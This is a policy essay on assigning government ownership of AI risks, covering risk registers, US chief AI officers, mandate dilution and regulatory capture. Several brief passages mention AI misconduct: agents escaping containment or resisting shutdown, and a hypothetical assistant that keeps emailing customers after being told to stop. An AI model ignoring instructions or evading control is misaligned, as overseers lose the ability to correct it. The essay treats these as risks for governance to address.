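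RAND carried out the first assessment for them and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline in the act. It covers supervolcanoes, asteroids, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. It treats AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes worse, and emphasises how uncertain any estimate is. That was reasonable in 2024, but the assessment was based on systems far less capable than today's, and the next one is not due until the 2030s on the ten-year cycle.

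The act makes two people accountable for an assessment and a plan, but it does not assign responsibility for preventing each catastrophe or give anyone new powers over AI developers. FEMA is strongest at helping people after a disaster, while a loss-of-control incident calls for action before the harm occurs.

The Netherlands has gone further towards a permanent central office. Its National Coordinator for Security and Counterterrorism, part of the justice ministry, coordinates the national security strategy, draws on a government-wide risk analysis, and runs the national crisis centre. One office can therefore follow a danger from the first warning to the emergency. The other ministries remain responsible for their own risks, so the office depends on those ministries for prevention.

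The Dutch coordinator also shows why such an office needs a clear legal mandate. In 2021 a newspaper revealed that its analysts, some using false names, had been following people on social media without a firm legal basis. An office responsible for every serious threat will always want more information, and so would one that watched AI companies.

### Owners who did not act

Listing a risk in a register doesn't oblige anyone to reduce it. In Britain, an earlier classified entry, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), described a flu pandemic that could infect half the population and kill up to 750,000 people. The Department of Health was responsible for the risk. In 2016 the government rehearsed such a pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and drew 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, it had fully acted on only eight of them.

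Supporters of registers can reply that the entry made it much easier to establish who had failed, and that Britain would hardly have been better prepared without it. Parliament could address the weakness by requiring each lead department to publish a plan for its gravest risks and to say which lessons from exercises it has not yet acted on, and why.

Such a duty would help less with AI than with pandemics. DHSC could have bought protective equipment and trained more contact tracers under powers it already had, but a department that owned the risk of loss of control couldn't order a laboratory to seal a test environment. Naming an owner would still be worthwhile. Nobody in Whitehall currently has to explain why such powers are missing, and the owner would have a strong reason to ask Parliament for them.

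### Scoring something that has never happened

Risk scores are least reliable for the events that matter most. In the 2017 register, officials listed a new infectious disease separately from pandemic flu and estimated that it would cause up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Officials had based their estimate on diseases such as SARS, which had barely reached the country.

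The British method is also hard to apply to loss of control over AI. Assessors estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data and models, looking five years ahead. For deliberate attacks, they look two years ahead and weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. An escaped AI agent fits neither approach well, because there is little history to draw on and there may be no human attacker to assess.

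The impact scale also stops too early. More than 1,000 deaths gets the top score of 5 for fatalities, so an accident that killed 2,000 people and a catastrophe that killed millions would score the same. An official who looked only at the scores could conclude that the two risks deserved similar effort.

An entry can still be useful despite these problems. The likelihood bands are wide, each covering a range about five times higher than the one before, so assessors need only a rough idea of the odds. They already record how confident they are. The government is also reviewing its method, and from 2027 it may consider several scenarios for a single risk, which would suit AI. The register already separates a regional power failure from a national one, and it could separate an escaped agent that disrupts a few companies for a week from one that nobody can shut down. This summer's incidents provide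 some evidence about the first scenario, but any number for the second would be close to a guess. It would be better to admit that and still plan for it.

Planners can also assess risks without estimating their likelihood. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes several ways AI might develop so that officials can test their policies against each. This helps officials find plans that fail in most futures, but it is less useful for securing funding, because the Treasury will ask a department requesting £50 million how likely the danger is.

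### An officer whom ministers can ignore

A chief risk officer with no budget and no power to give orders might achieve very little. For example, Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, said he lost his job after warning that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS rejected his account, but it needed a rescue in 2008. A parliamentary commission on banking concluded in 2013 that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security. The lines formally existed, but the people who brought in money had more influence than the people who questioned the risks.

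Ministers also have less reason than bank executives to listen to a risk officer. A bank that ignores its risk officer may collapse while the same executives are in charge, but a minister who puts off preparing for a rare catastrophe will usually have left the post before it happens.

A government chief risk officer could have influence without power over policy, as Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, does. The office cannot change taxes, but the law requires it to publish forecasts and protects its independence. When the government announced large tax cuts in September 2022 without a forecast from the office, investors were alarmed, and later governments have been much more careful to involve it. A risk officer could have similar protection through a fixed term, direct access to the prime minister, and a duty to publish a yearly report to which ministers must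 reply.

The comparison is a little generous, because bond markets react to a careless budget within hours, while a poor plan for loss of control may have no consequences until it fails. The officer would have to rely mostly on publicity, through Parliament and the press. It would also matter who the officer reported to. In 2021 the Cabinet Office was the obvious place for the post, but it now runs AI strategy, AI adoption and AISI, so an officer who reported to its ministers would be checking those ministers' own programmes. An office that reported to Parliament, as the National Audit Office does, would find it easier to say publicly that loss of control still has no owner.

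## Chief AI officers and the difference between using AI and answering for its risks

The United States has no risk officer for the whole government, but every large federal department has a chief AI officer. These officers mostly oversee their own department's use of AI, although their title suggests that they answer for the dangers of AI. A government can therefore have dozens of them and still have no one responsible for the risks that AI companies create for the public.

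Three kinds of risk are easy to confuse here:

- An agency's own AI systems can harm the people it serves, for example by wrongly stopping a benefit payment. The agency can deal with this by changing its software or switching it off.
- Companies in a sector that the agency regulates can sell or use unsafe AI. The agency needs legal power over those companies, and often has it.
- Frontier models can create dangers that belong to no sector, such as loss of control. Dealing with these takes power over the developers, which no federal agency has in general.

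### Two memoranda from the White House budget office

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required agencies to appoint chief AI officers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, defined the job in March 2024. Its memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), gave agencies 60 days to fill the post and listed 21 duties: ten for coordination, four for promoting AI and seven for managing risk. The officer had to keep an inventory of the agency's AI uses and serve as vice-chair of a board led by the deputy secretary. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's safety or rights, or stop using it.

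What agencies had already done under Biden's order stayed in place after Trump revoked it, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out. In April 2025 OMB replaced its earlier memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which kept the chief AI officer posts, boards and inventories but changed the emphasis. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the officers' new role as "change agents and AI advocates".

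| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties | 21, in three groups | 10, starting with promoting responsible adoption |
| Minimum rank at the 24 largest agencies | Senior executive | Senior executive |
| Minimum rank elsewhere | GS-15, the top ordinary civil service grade | GS-14 |
| AI that needs extra safeguards | "Safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" |
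| Who can decide that a use on OMB's list does not need them | The chief AI officer, in person | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer |
| Who can waive a safeguard | The chief AI officer | The chief AI officer |

The change in who decides weakens ownership even of an agency's own AI. M-25-21 calls for officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to decide whether to accept risks, which is quicker and leaves the decision with people who know the programme. The chief AI officer can still overrule them and class a use as high-impact. But if a tool they exempted later hurts someone, the chief AI officer can say that the officials made the decision.

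The two administrations hardly differ on risks to the wider public. Both memoranda exclude rules for AI outside government, investigations of AI providers, general standards for testing AI, most basic research, and national security systems. Even M-24-10, the more cautious of the two, says it addresses only "a subset of AI risks".

### The officers' council

The officers of the 24 largest agencies sit on the Chief AI Officer Council, which OMB chairs. The White House science office and the intelligence director's office also have seats. The council shares templates and good examples, and coordinates how agencies develop and use AI in their own work. It will expire in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

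Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, call Biden's approach "governance-led adoption" and Trump's "adoption-led governance". They compared 17 members of the Biden-era council with nine current ones and found that the current group leans more towards cybersecurity and operations. Those lists are short, and both include a secretary of state, so they are a poor guide to who does the work. Their reading of the policy is more convincing. They expect agencies to judge officers mainly on whether the officers get AI systems running, with risk management as a supporting safeguard. As of June 2026, more than a year after M-25-21, they described the council as still in the early stages of organisation.

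### What changed in 2026

The new 2026 instructions also covered the government's own use of AI. Agencies had until 11 March to update their purchasing policies under another OMB memorandum, which requires the language models they buy to be politically neutral, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The deadline for documenting safeguards on high-impact AI was in April.

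In August the federal personnel office narrowed what those safeguards are likely to cover. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports the office's view that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't count as high-impact. AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision, so a tool that only helps a human decide can fall outside the definition. That is reasonable as long as the human has time to decide. Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026) reports that two months later an Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

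Responsibility for frontier models went to Jay Clayton's task force, not the officers' council. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would also run the cyber office until the Senate confirmed a permanent director. He was meant to share work on the White House accord with the national cyber director, so for now he is responsible for both sides of that work.

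### A second job for most officers

The best data on chief AI officers come from October 2024. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, searched the websites of 266 agencies and found 80 named officers, including one at each of the 24 largest agencies. Seventy-one of the 80 officers (89%) also held another post, most often chief information officer.

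Both memoranda allow this, and some officers defended it in interviews. An existing official knows the agency's systems and can start at once, and a small agency may not have enough AI work for a full-time post. Officers in larger agencies saw more value in a dedicated role, because inquiries from Congress, oversight bodies and the press already took up much of their time.

The officers' expertise was also uneven. Only 45 of the 80 had identifiable experience in technology outside government, and fewer had worked specifically on AI. One interviewee thought the council itself knew too little about AI. The Justice Department was the only agency to appoint someone from outside government, a computer science professor.

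Money was short as well. About two-thirds of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department, which requested much more, those that did asked for an average of $270,000 to support their chief AI officer, which might pay for one or two specialists.

Nobody seems to have published a turnover rate for chief AI officers, but many have left. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers. OMB also called Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, its chief AI officer. He was due to leave at the end of August, according to DiMolfetta's *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* (2026).

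The officers have also lost staff. In *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, Brookings examined federal AI job listings and found that about a quarter dated from 2024 or later. Many of the people hired were still on probation when mass dismissals began in February 2025, which made them easy to fire. The Federation of American Scientists worries that agencies with small budgets will struggle to build the safeguards that richer ones can afford. Some of the agencies with small budgets run the tools that most affect poor people.

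### Inventories and audits

The inventories are the officers' most useful product, because they let outsiders see what AI an agency uses. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported uses. The new officers were supposed to improve this. Wang and colleagues found that by October 2024, 31 of the 42 agencies that had published compliance plans described a process for collecting information about AI uses from all their parts, but only half explained how they would make sure it was complete.

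GAO's other findings show a similar improvement in meeting formal requirements. In 2023 it reported that OMB had not issued guidance required by a 2020 law, and that the personnel office had not created a job category for AI specialists. The next year it found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the requirements it checked on AI management and hiring from Biden's order. But those requirements were mostly about setting up the system. An agency could meet all of them and still run a harmful tool, and GAO could not have used them to learn whether a frontier developer was testing its models safely.

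### Britain's version of the same gap

The British government also makes each department responsible for its own AI. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, published its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* in May 2026. The guide gives departments' audit committees questions to ask, including whether the executive committee has a senior leader who understands both the organisation's priorities and the technology. It finds that organisation-wide leadership for AI is in many cases "not yet clearly established".

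The guide covers other people's use of AI only as a threat to the department. Members of the public might use AI to flood an office with applications, and criminals might use it for fraud or cyberattacks. That focus is reasonable in a guide for committees that each oversee one organisation. The guide pointed to the science department for national policy, but the prime minister broke up that department two months later.

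### One health department, three dangers

Suppose the chief AI officer of the US Department of Health and Human Services learns of three problems in the same week. The department runs hospitals for Native Americans through the Indian Health Service, and it includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

**A biased triage tool.** One of the department's hospitals uses software to decide which patients need care first, and the software ranks some groups too low. This can happen without anyone intending it. A 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used program that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, they had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

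The officer's role plainly covers this. Under M-25-21, the process should go roughly like this:

1. The hospital reports the tool for the inventory, and the department classes it as high-impact because its output largely decides who gets treated first.
2. Staff test it before use and assess the quality of its data and its possible effects on civil rights.
3. An independent reviewer examines the tool before an official accepts the risk.
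4. The department monitors the results, and stops using the tool if it does not meet the minimum practices.

The officer must make sure these steps happen, and would have to explain to the health secretary why the steps had failed to detect the bias. The officer could also waive a step, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical work.

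If a company sells hospitals an AI system that misses tumours on scans, the FDA can investigate and seek a recall. The department's chief AI officer has no part in that decision, because M-25-21 does not cover regulation of companies. But if the department's own hospitals have bought the system, the officer is responsible for how they use it. The officer could get it switched off there, but private hospitals could keep using it. A sensible officer would also warn the FDA, although the memorandum does not list this as a duty.

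If a developer's new frontier model gave unusually good advice on making a virus more dangerous, the health department's chief AI officer would have no authority over the model, even though the department includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and would be at the centre of any outbreak. Even government scientists' use of the model for basic research would fall outside the memorandum. The health secretary could still ask the officer for advice, because the officer is the department's senior adviser on AI. Beyond that, the country would rely on the Commerce Department's voluntary tests and Clayton's task force.

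### Could these posts become something more?

The chief AI officer posts have lasted through a change of president, even though the two administrations wanted different things from them. The officers know their agencies and can reach the deputy secretary, and the council already brings them together with the intelligence director's staff. OMB could widen their duties with another memorandum, without a vote in Congress. It could, for example, have each officer report AI dangers that the agency's inspectors and scientists notice in their sectors. After the attack on Hugging Face, good inventories could also have helped the council identify which agencies relied on models from the site.

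OMB cannot give the officers power over AI developers, since that takes a law. A wider role would also conflict with their present one. The officers are supposed to speed up adoption, but they also decide whether to waive safeguards, which creates the same tension as in bodies that both promote and regulate an industry. An officer who told the public that a popular model was dangerous might have to justify the agency's recent purchase of it. Most of the officers would also be doing this on top of another job.

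When agencies were filling their chief AI officer posts, Jules Polonetsky, who had been chief privacy officer at the internet companies DoubleClick and AOL, warned in Axios' *A chief privacy officer's view of CAIOs* (2024) that without real power such roles "can just be for show". Adding frontier risk to the officers' duties without adding staff or authority would make that more likely, because Congress might believe it had found an owner for the risk.

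Chief AI officers would be more useful as contacts for whoever owns cross-cutting AI risks than as the owners. If a regulator or safety institute found a dangerous ability in a model, it could warn every large agency through them within a day, and they could report back what their agencies were seeing.

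## Whether one agency can handle present-day harms and catastrophic risks together

If Congress or Parliament names an owner for AI risks, it will have to decide which risks that owner should cover. One agency could deal with everything from chatbots that give bad medical advice to loss of control over AI, or one body could handle present-day harms while another prepares for catastrophes. Tutt's proposed agency would have covered dangerous algorithms of every kind, while H.R. 9925 is mainly about catastrophic risks from a few developers.

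### What a single agency would gain

Present-day harms and catastrophic risks can come from the same model. AISI reports that widely available chatbots have influenced young people towards self-harm. The general-purpose models behind such chatbots can also help people attack computer networks. Investigating either problem takes the same access, records and scarce testers, so two agencies would compete for staff and send developers duplicate requests.

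Small failures can also be early signs of large ones. In September Narayan told Parliament that in each of the summer's reported incidents, people had left an AI agent to work for hours or days, and the agent had decided on its own how to do the task. Milder versions of this behaviour may well appear first in ordinary complaints. Suppose a small firm reports that its AI assistant kept emailing customers after someone told it to stop. A consumer agency might get the firm a refund and close the case. An agency that was also responsible for loss of control would have reason to investigate why the assistant ignored the instruction and whether the developer's other models do the same.

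Davies and Smakman (2024) make a related case for monitoring AI after release in *New rules?*, a study of British regulation for the Ada Lovelace Institute. An AI system's behaviour can change with new data, and a good result in one setting may reveal little about how the system will perform in another. But they found that regulators in some other sectors had not done such monitoring very well, and thought better funding would help.

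A broad agency might also get that funding more easily. Most voters will never notice an agency that only prepares for disasters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote before the summer's break-ins, which may have changed what people worry about. Still, an agency that helps people every week has more defenders when ministers want to cut its budget.

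### Why the work might belong in separate agencies

An investigator who handles a complaint about an unfair loan needs to know lending and discrimination law. Preparing for loss of control over an AI system requires engineers who can find weaknesses in a test environment and officials who can manage an emergency at night. Complaints have deadlines in weeks, but a containment rule may have no visible benefit for years because it works by preventing incidents.

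The two jobs also have different constituencies. Consumer groups, unions and civil rights organisations press for action on everyday harms, while pressure to address catastrophic risk comes more from AI researchers and security officials. Legislators often hear from people who have lost money or a benefit payment, but rarely hear about disasters that an agency prevented.

Taylor Owen, a professor at McGill University, argued for separate regimes for consumer AI products and emergencies in 2026 testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. An earlier Canadian bill would have created one regulator for a wide range of AI, but Owen doubted that Canada or many other countries were still heading that way. He would put consumer products such as chatbots under rules like those already proposed for social media, with duties to assess risks and be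 open about them. He thought emergencies needed "fundamentally different" treatment, much as health care and finance already have their own authorities for systemic risks.

Owen's plan for consumer harms is fairly concrete, because Canada has already consulted widely on online safety rules. His plan for emergencies is much vaguer, and he told the committee he did not know what emergency powers the law already contained. This is a practical problem with separate regimes, because a government can build the popular and familiar one, announce that it has dealt with AI, and never build the other.

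### The economics of mandate dilution

Mandate dilution occurs when an agency neglects one task because its others are more urgent, more visible or easier to measure. The best-known model of it comes from research on pay, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The paper begins with teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of this approach expect teachers to spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity and good writing.

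In the simplest version, an agent divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. The employer pays *b* + *ax*, where *b* is a fixed wage, *x* is the measured work and *a* is the reward for each unit of it. The agent willingly does a certain amount of work even when *a* is zero. Work beyond that amount is a burden, and the size of the burden depends only on the total work across both tasks.

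Suppose an AI agency's staff willingly do 100 weeks of work a year. They can settle complaints, which the legislature can count, or prepare for loss of control, which it cannot. The legislature needs both, so it values the year at the weeks spent on complaints multiplied by the weeks spent on preparation. It then considers rewarding the agency with one point for each week's worth of settled complaints:

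| | No reward (*a* = 0) | One point per week of complaints (*a* = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks on complaints | 50 | 120 |
| Weeks on preparation | 50 | 0 |
| Total weeks | 100 | 120 |
| Value to the legislature | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 120 × 0 = 0 |

Without the reward, the staff don't mind how they divide their time, so they follow instructions and split it evenly. With the reward, moving a week from preparation to complaints earns a point and takes no extra effort, so they spend all their time on complaints and the agency achieves nothing of value. They also work longer. If the burden of working *T* weeks is (*T* − 100)²/40 points once *T* passes 100, the point earned by an extra week outweighs the added burden until *T* reaches 120.

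Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in a case like this the best contract does not reward results. The employee will do both tasks only if an extra hour pays the same in each. Since the employer cannot reward the unmeasured task, it has to stop rewarding the measured one.

This depends on both tasks being essential. If the legislature added the weeks together, the reward would raise the value from 100 to 120. This also depends on the tasks competing for time, which makes them economic substitutes. If the tasks are complements, so that doing one makes the other easier, the case for rewarding the one the employer can measure is stronger.

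The article also finds that the best way to divide many tasks between two workers is to give each task to only one of them, with the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in the other. The first worker can then have strong rewards without neglecting anything. This result is limited as an argument for two AI agencies because the model leaves out any benefit from having the same worker do related tasks, which is the main benefit that supporters of a single agency expect.

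Civil servants seldom earn a bonus for each case, so Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) study officials who work hard to build a reputation in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*. They find that having multiple missions weakens this motive, especially when the missions are "fuzzy" and outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is pursuing. Roughly, an official gets less credit for a good result if nobody can tell what the official was trying to do. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, effort shifts from one task to the other, but here officials may put less effort into all their work. Specialised officials have stronger incentives, and agencies with multiple missions tend to get less autonomy.

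Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies this kind of theory to American federal agencies. He expects an agency to neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easy to measure. His main case is the US Forest Service, which some observers accuse of putting timber production ahead of its other duties. Timber is easier to count than rare animals, which are often hard even to find.

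Biber stresses that an agency can neglect a goal without being lazy or influenced by industry. Even if the agency wants what Congress wants, Congress can't be sure of that, so it judges the agency by the results it can see. Agencies could in principle find better ways to measure the neglected goal, but their habits and the kind of people they recruit often make this harder.

### Where the theory may not fit an AI agency

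Handling complaints and working on catastrophic risks may support each other. Once an agency has negotiated access to a model's records for a fraud case, it takes little extra work to check the same records for signs that the model evades instructions. This holds for complaints about how a frontier model behaves, but much less for a dispute over a lender's use of a simple scoring program. A broad agency would probably get many more complaints about simple programs than about frontier models.

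The incentives Congress can use are also much cruder than a private employer's. Biber lists unpleasant hearings, changes to the budget and changes to the agency's jurisdiction, all of which take up legislators' time. A real agency would therefore probably not move every week of work to complaints. It might still move too many weeks, because a backlog of angry complainants could easily lead to a hearing.

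AI specialists often care which task they do, unlike the staff in the numerical example. Some could earn far more at a private company but join the government because they worry about catastrophic risks. An agency full of such people might neglect the complaints instead.

Catastrophic risks are sometimes easier to measure than present-day harms. AISI's December test of GPT-6.2 Astra gave a clearer result than most studies of bias can, because people disagree about what counts as fair. Showing that a containment rule prevented an escape is much harder. Even an agency that specialised in catastrophic risks might therefore do too many capability tests and too few inspections of how developers contain their models.

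### A financial regulator that did both jobs

Britain once gave a similar pair of tasks to a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which protected banks' customers and checked that the banks were sound. In October 2008 the government had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland, and in 2011 the FSA published a report on its own part in the failure. Between January 2006 and July 2007, the FSA's board had discussed 61 major topics, and only one had to do with the soundness of banks.

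Crowding out was not the only cause, because politicians at the time also wanted the FSA to regulate banks lightly. But the board's agenda is close to what the theory predicts. In 2013 the government split the FSA into the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, which oversees whether they are financially sound. Both now regulate large banks, so they have to coordinate. It is hard to tell whether the split has worked, because crises like the one in 2008 are rare.

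### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

When AISI began in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted it to explore every risk from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's priorities, and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

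Ministers presented this as a clarification. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had also studied whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on those subjects. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to a Commons committee that his department, which no longer exists, would handle bias through other programmes.

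A government spokesperson told SC UK that the mandate was now "crystal clear" and matched what the public expected. If Dewatripont and colleagues are right about fuzzy missions, the clearer mandate should have made the institute work better.

Critics on both sides objected to the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute worried that nobody would now deal with a range of harms the government had promised to tackle. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. By contrast, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that "security" suggests an attacker, and so leaves out systems that fail on their own. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is safe. Khlaaf, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed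 the attention to military uses of AI but feared that superficial checks would make unready systems look safe.

The institute narrowed its work less than some of these critics expected, and the clearest loss was its work on bias. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them. AISI later set up a Societal Resilience Team and published a study of how AI persuades people. It also funded research into the design of AI companions, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant*.

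People who worry about mandate dilution usually expect nearly the opposite of this. A minister chose to drop a social harm from the institute's remit and keep the extreme risks, and the change did not come from a build-up of complaints. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge the institute highly effective over its first three years. Its narrower focus may have helped, but so may its talented staff and early access to models, and no institute with the old remit exists for comparison.

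### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics think that even discussing catastrophic AI risks distracts people from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, though *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial. If such talk does distract people, an agency responsible for both kinds of risk might lose public support for its work on present harms.

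Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether narratives about catastrophic risks distract people from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

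Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter, and those in the third answered all three questions. In the third, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes and that present harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. Reading about catastrophe raised their rating of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not consistently lower their concern about present harms.

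One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such effect.

The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study to argue that most claims of this kind of distraction are false. The experiments support that for public opinion, at least right after people read a few headlines. They are much weaker evidence about agencies, because a person can worry more about both problems at once, but an engineer who spends a week on a fraud case cannot spend the same week testing containment. The experiments also didn't measure how legislators divide money between the two.

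### Designs between one agency and two

A government could keep both jobs in one agency and try to protect each from the other. The simplest way is to create separate divisions that share a testing laboratory. Each division would have its own head with one clear mission, and both would share the scarce technical staff and access to models.

The FDA has moved some way in this direction. Critics had long complained that medicines overshadowed food there. In October 2021 a whistleblower sent the agency a complaint about a baby formula factory, and senior officials did not see it for months. The FDA has since put most of its work on food under a single deputy commissioner. But divisions still share a leader, and the FSA's experience suggests that leaders can run out of attention before the agency runs out of money. The head of a catastrophe division should therefore be able to take an urgent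 warning straight to a minister or the legislature.

Ring-fencing goes further by reserving money for one purpose. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that the FDA may spend only on reviewing drugs, and the law also requires the agency to spend a minimum amount of its own money on those reviews. Reviews became faster, but in 2002 Congress's auditors found that the FDA's other work was getting a smaller share of its money and staff. A ring-fence for catastrophic risk could similarly reduce the share for work on everyday harms whenever the whole budget was tight. It would also have to cover staff, or a manager could keep to the budget on paper and still move engineers to everyday harms each time complaints piled up.

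The least expensive option would be to require the agency to publish one report on everyday harms and another on its readiness for catastrophe, so that progress on complaints could not hide poor preparation. The second report could include how many developers' test environments the agency had inspected, how many faults remained, and how long it took to stop a runaway agent in an exercise. This resembles Biber's suggestion that Congress make agencies develop better information about the goals they undervalue. The agency could still cheat by choosing easy exercises, so someone else should design them.

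Biber also suggests having a second agency watch the first. It could act as a "lobbyist" that only comments, or as a "regulator" whose decisions the first agency must follow. A safety institute could play the first role by publishing its view of how well an AI regulator was preparing for loss of control. That would take few resources, but the AI regulator could ignore it. Binding decisions would be harder to ignore but could lead to delays and lawsuits.

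The EU's AI Office, whose small staff now has to cover both models and many consumer products, would be a good place to try reserving some posts for systemic risk. The Commission could probably do this without amending the AI Act, because it largely decides how to organise its own staff.

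## Whether a single AI regulator is easier for industry to capture

Even an agency with one clear mission can end up serving the companies it oversees at the public's expense, which is known as regulatory capture. Critics of a single AI regulator think a handful of rich companies could easily capture it, since they would have only one agency to win over. Supporters reply that those companies would find a dozen small agencies even easier to capture.

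### Lobbying, jobs, information and outlook

Lobbying is the most visible way companies seek influence. They meet officials, comment on draft rules and give money to politicians who share their views. Much of this is useful, because a regulator needs to hear from AI developers to write good rules.

An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to annoy it, even if nobody asks for a favour. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz use a formal model to show why a company may prefer hiring regulators to bribing them. When it publicly hires a friendly regulator, the next regulator learns that friendliness can lead to a job. This requires no explicit deal, so ordinary anti-corruption rules are hard to apply. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in a 2018 study that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

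A regulator may also depend on companies for information. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. Such dependence can suit both sides. If an official who is short of time adopts a company's draft standard, the official meets the deadline and the company gets the standard it wanted.

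Industry capture is hardest to detect when it comes from a shared outlook. Officials who admire AI developers and attend the same conferences may come to see the risks as the developers do, and believe they reached that view themselves.

### From Stigler's claim to a stricter test

The modern debate began in 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now cite the article as the classic statement of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase there.

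Stigler thought that an industry with political power would usually prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidies. He noted that the federal airline regulator had not allowed a single new major carrier since 1938. He also found signs of railway influence in states' weight limits for lorries in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but half as much if it served two or more and so competed with trains.

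His method was to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this proves too little, since almost any rule benefits somebody. They want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for others to challenge.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
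3. Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. Olney thought the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while barely supervising anything. Carpenter and Moss note that the letter, which scholars have often quoted as evidence of capture, shows only what one interested observer expected to happen.

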